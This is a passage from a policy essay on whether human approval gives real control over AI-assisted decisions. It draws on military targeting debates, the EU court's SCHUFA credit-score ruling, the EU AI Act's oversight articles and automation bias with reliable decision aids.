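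Six anonymous insiders' accounts of the same practice are substantial evidence, though outsiders can't tell how widespread it was. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, what they opened and how many names they rejected would help settle the matter. The army's directives can't settle it because they show only what analysts were supposed to do.

### The 2026 testimony and the Pentagon's checks

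Congress heard a similar worry about American forces on 16 September 2026, when witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the notice for a House hearing that day, lists five witnesses, none of whom appeared for the Pentagon. They came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

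Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, argues that the speed and scale of AI-assisted decisions must stay within what human minds can handle, and warns that automation bias can erode legal judgement. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) points out that decision aids, like autonomous weapons, change the human role in targeting.

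The Pentagon's account is more reassuring. Stanley, its AI chief, told Congress in May that engineers had worked alongside Maven's users to build tools that "amplify human judgment". President Trump has said that a human will always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of military AI, acknowledges that commanders and operators are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently, but doubts that they always do.

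At arms talks in Geneva in March, American representatives resisted fixed requirements for human control but insisted that people remain responsible for lethal decisions (Lieber Institute, *Human Responsibility Retained*, 2026). That position settles who must answer for a strike, but a commander can be fully responsible for a strike they had no real chance to question. The witnesses were concerned about whether the responsible person can exercise any control over the strike.

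The Pentagon could answer much of this criticism by publishing how many of Maven's proposals people rejected, how long they took to review them, and how many planted errors they caught. It has already published how many targets its forces struck and how quickly.

In July, three House members introduced a bill that would write one of the five conditions into law by making commanders check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This improves on requiring approval alone, but a non-AI source isn't necessarily independent. An old database entry would count as a non-AI source even if the AI had taken the target from it.

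Another part of the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons. Because of the "or", a 20-second approval alone might satisfy this requirement. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that the bill would write the directive's vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

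A House draft of the annual defence bill goes further in one respect, calling for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The checkpoint software would fall under those guidelines even though it does not fire weapons.

### When a score is the decision

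European law already treats some influential scores as decisions. The case that established this began when a German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The bureau gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, the credit bureau, knew how its score worked but argued that only the bank made a decision. This argument would have left the right with little force, because the bank couldn't explain the score.

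In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in granting or refusing a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with low scores. Such an automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

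The ruling doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score. Suppose 200 applicants fall below a bank's cut-off and the bank refuses 196. As at the checkpoint, the rate of agreement suggests heavy reliance but doesn't prove it, because staff might have reached the same decisions from income records and bank statements. The bank would need to show what staff examined and whether a good record could outweigh a bad score.

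The GDPR wouldn't apply to an army checkpoint, because national defence is outside its scope, but the Court's reasoning is still useful there. The Court focused on the output that determines the result rather than on the person who formally decides, which makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by having a clerk approve the output.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the conditions under which people supervise a machine. It applies its strictest general requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include those for credit scoring and many police uses. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,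 training, authority and support.

These articles cover competence well and the power to refuse fairly well, but they cover time much less. They also contain no general requirement for independent evidence, so a bank employee could understand a credit model perfectly and still have nothing to compare its score with.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as live face recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule would protect people better if one of the two had to examine evidence other than the photographs. That might have prevented some of the wrongful arrests that followed face-recognition matches.

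These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the checkpoint either.

### Agreement with a reliable aid

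Demanding that people disagree with machines more often would be a mistake. When an aid is far more accurate than its user, agreeing with it almost every time is efficient and isn't a sign that the user has lost control. Pilots who obey their collision-avoidance system aren't failing to supervise it. The weaker students in Douer and Meyer's experiment did worse because they insisted on using their own judgement.

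The usual explanation for why human approval becomes a formality is that reliable systems make people careless. *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), by Pfaff, who also co-wrote the fuzzy-logic proposal for targeting, describes an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. They argue that people who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one and their skills fade, while a system that fails more often keeps them alert.

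A more reliable aid can do less harm even if its user has stopped catching mistakes. Suppose one aid makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its alert user catches 40, while a better aid makes five and its bored user catches none. Ten mistakes get through with the first aid and five with the second. But if fog makes the better aid as unreliable as the other, its bored user lets through all 50. The danger arises when an aid's reliability depends on conditions and its user no longer notices when they change.

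A long record of agreement may also contain very few of the cases that matter. A nuclear early-warning system can be right every day for decades by reporting that no attack is under way. That record gives an officer hardly any reason to trust the system when it reports an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that users of such systems could surrender their judgement in a crisis, when an error would do the most harm.

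Pfaff also distinguishes labels from plans. An operator can in principle check whether a vehicle is a tank and use the result to improve the software. Nobody can check a forecast of an enemy commander's intentions in the same way, and a sound plan can fail. An officer's habit of agreeing with accurate labels therefore doesn't justify agreeing with a recommendation to "stop by force" on the same screen.

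The objection is right that routine agreement proves nothing by itself, but that doesn't justify counting the agreement as a safeguard. If the officer can't or needn't check, the commander has in practice delegated the action to the software, and should test and limit the software as though it acted alone. Such delegation may be acceptable for lowering a barrier in clear weather. For aimed fire, the commander is relying on human judgement, and an officer who approves most of the planted errors is not providing it.
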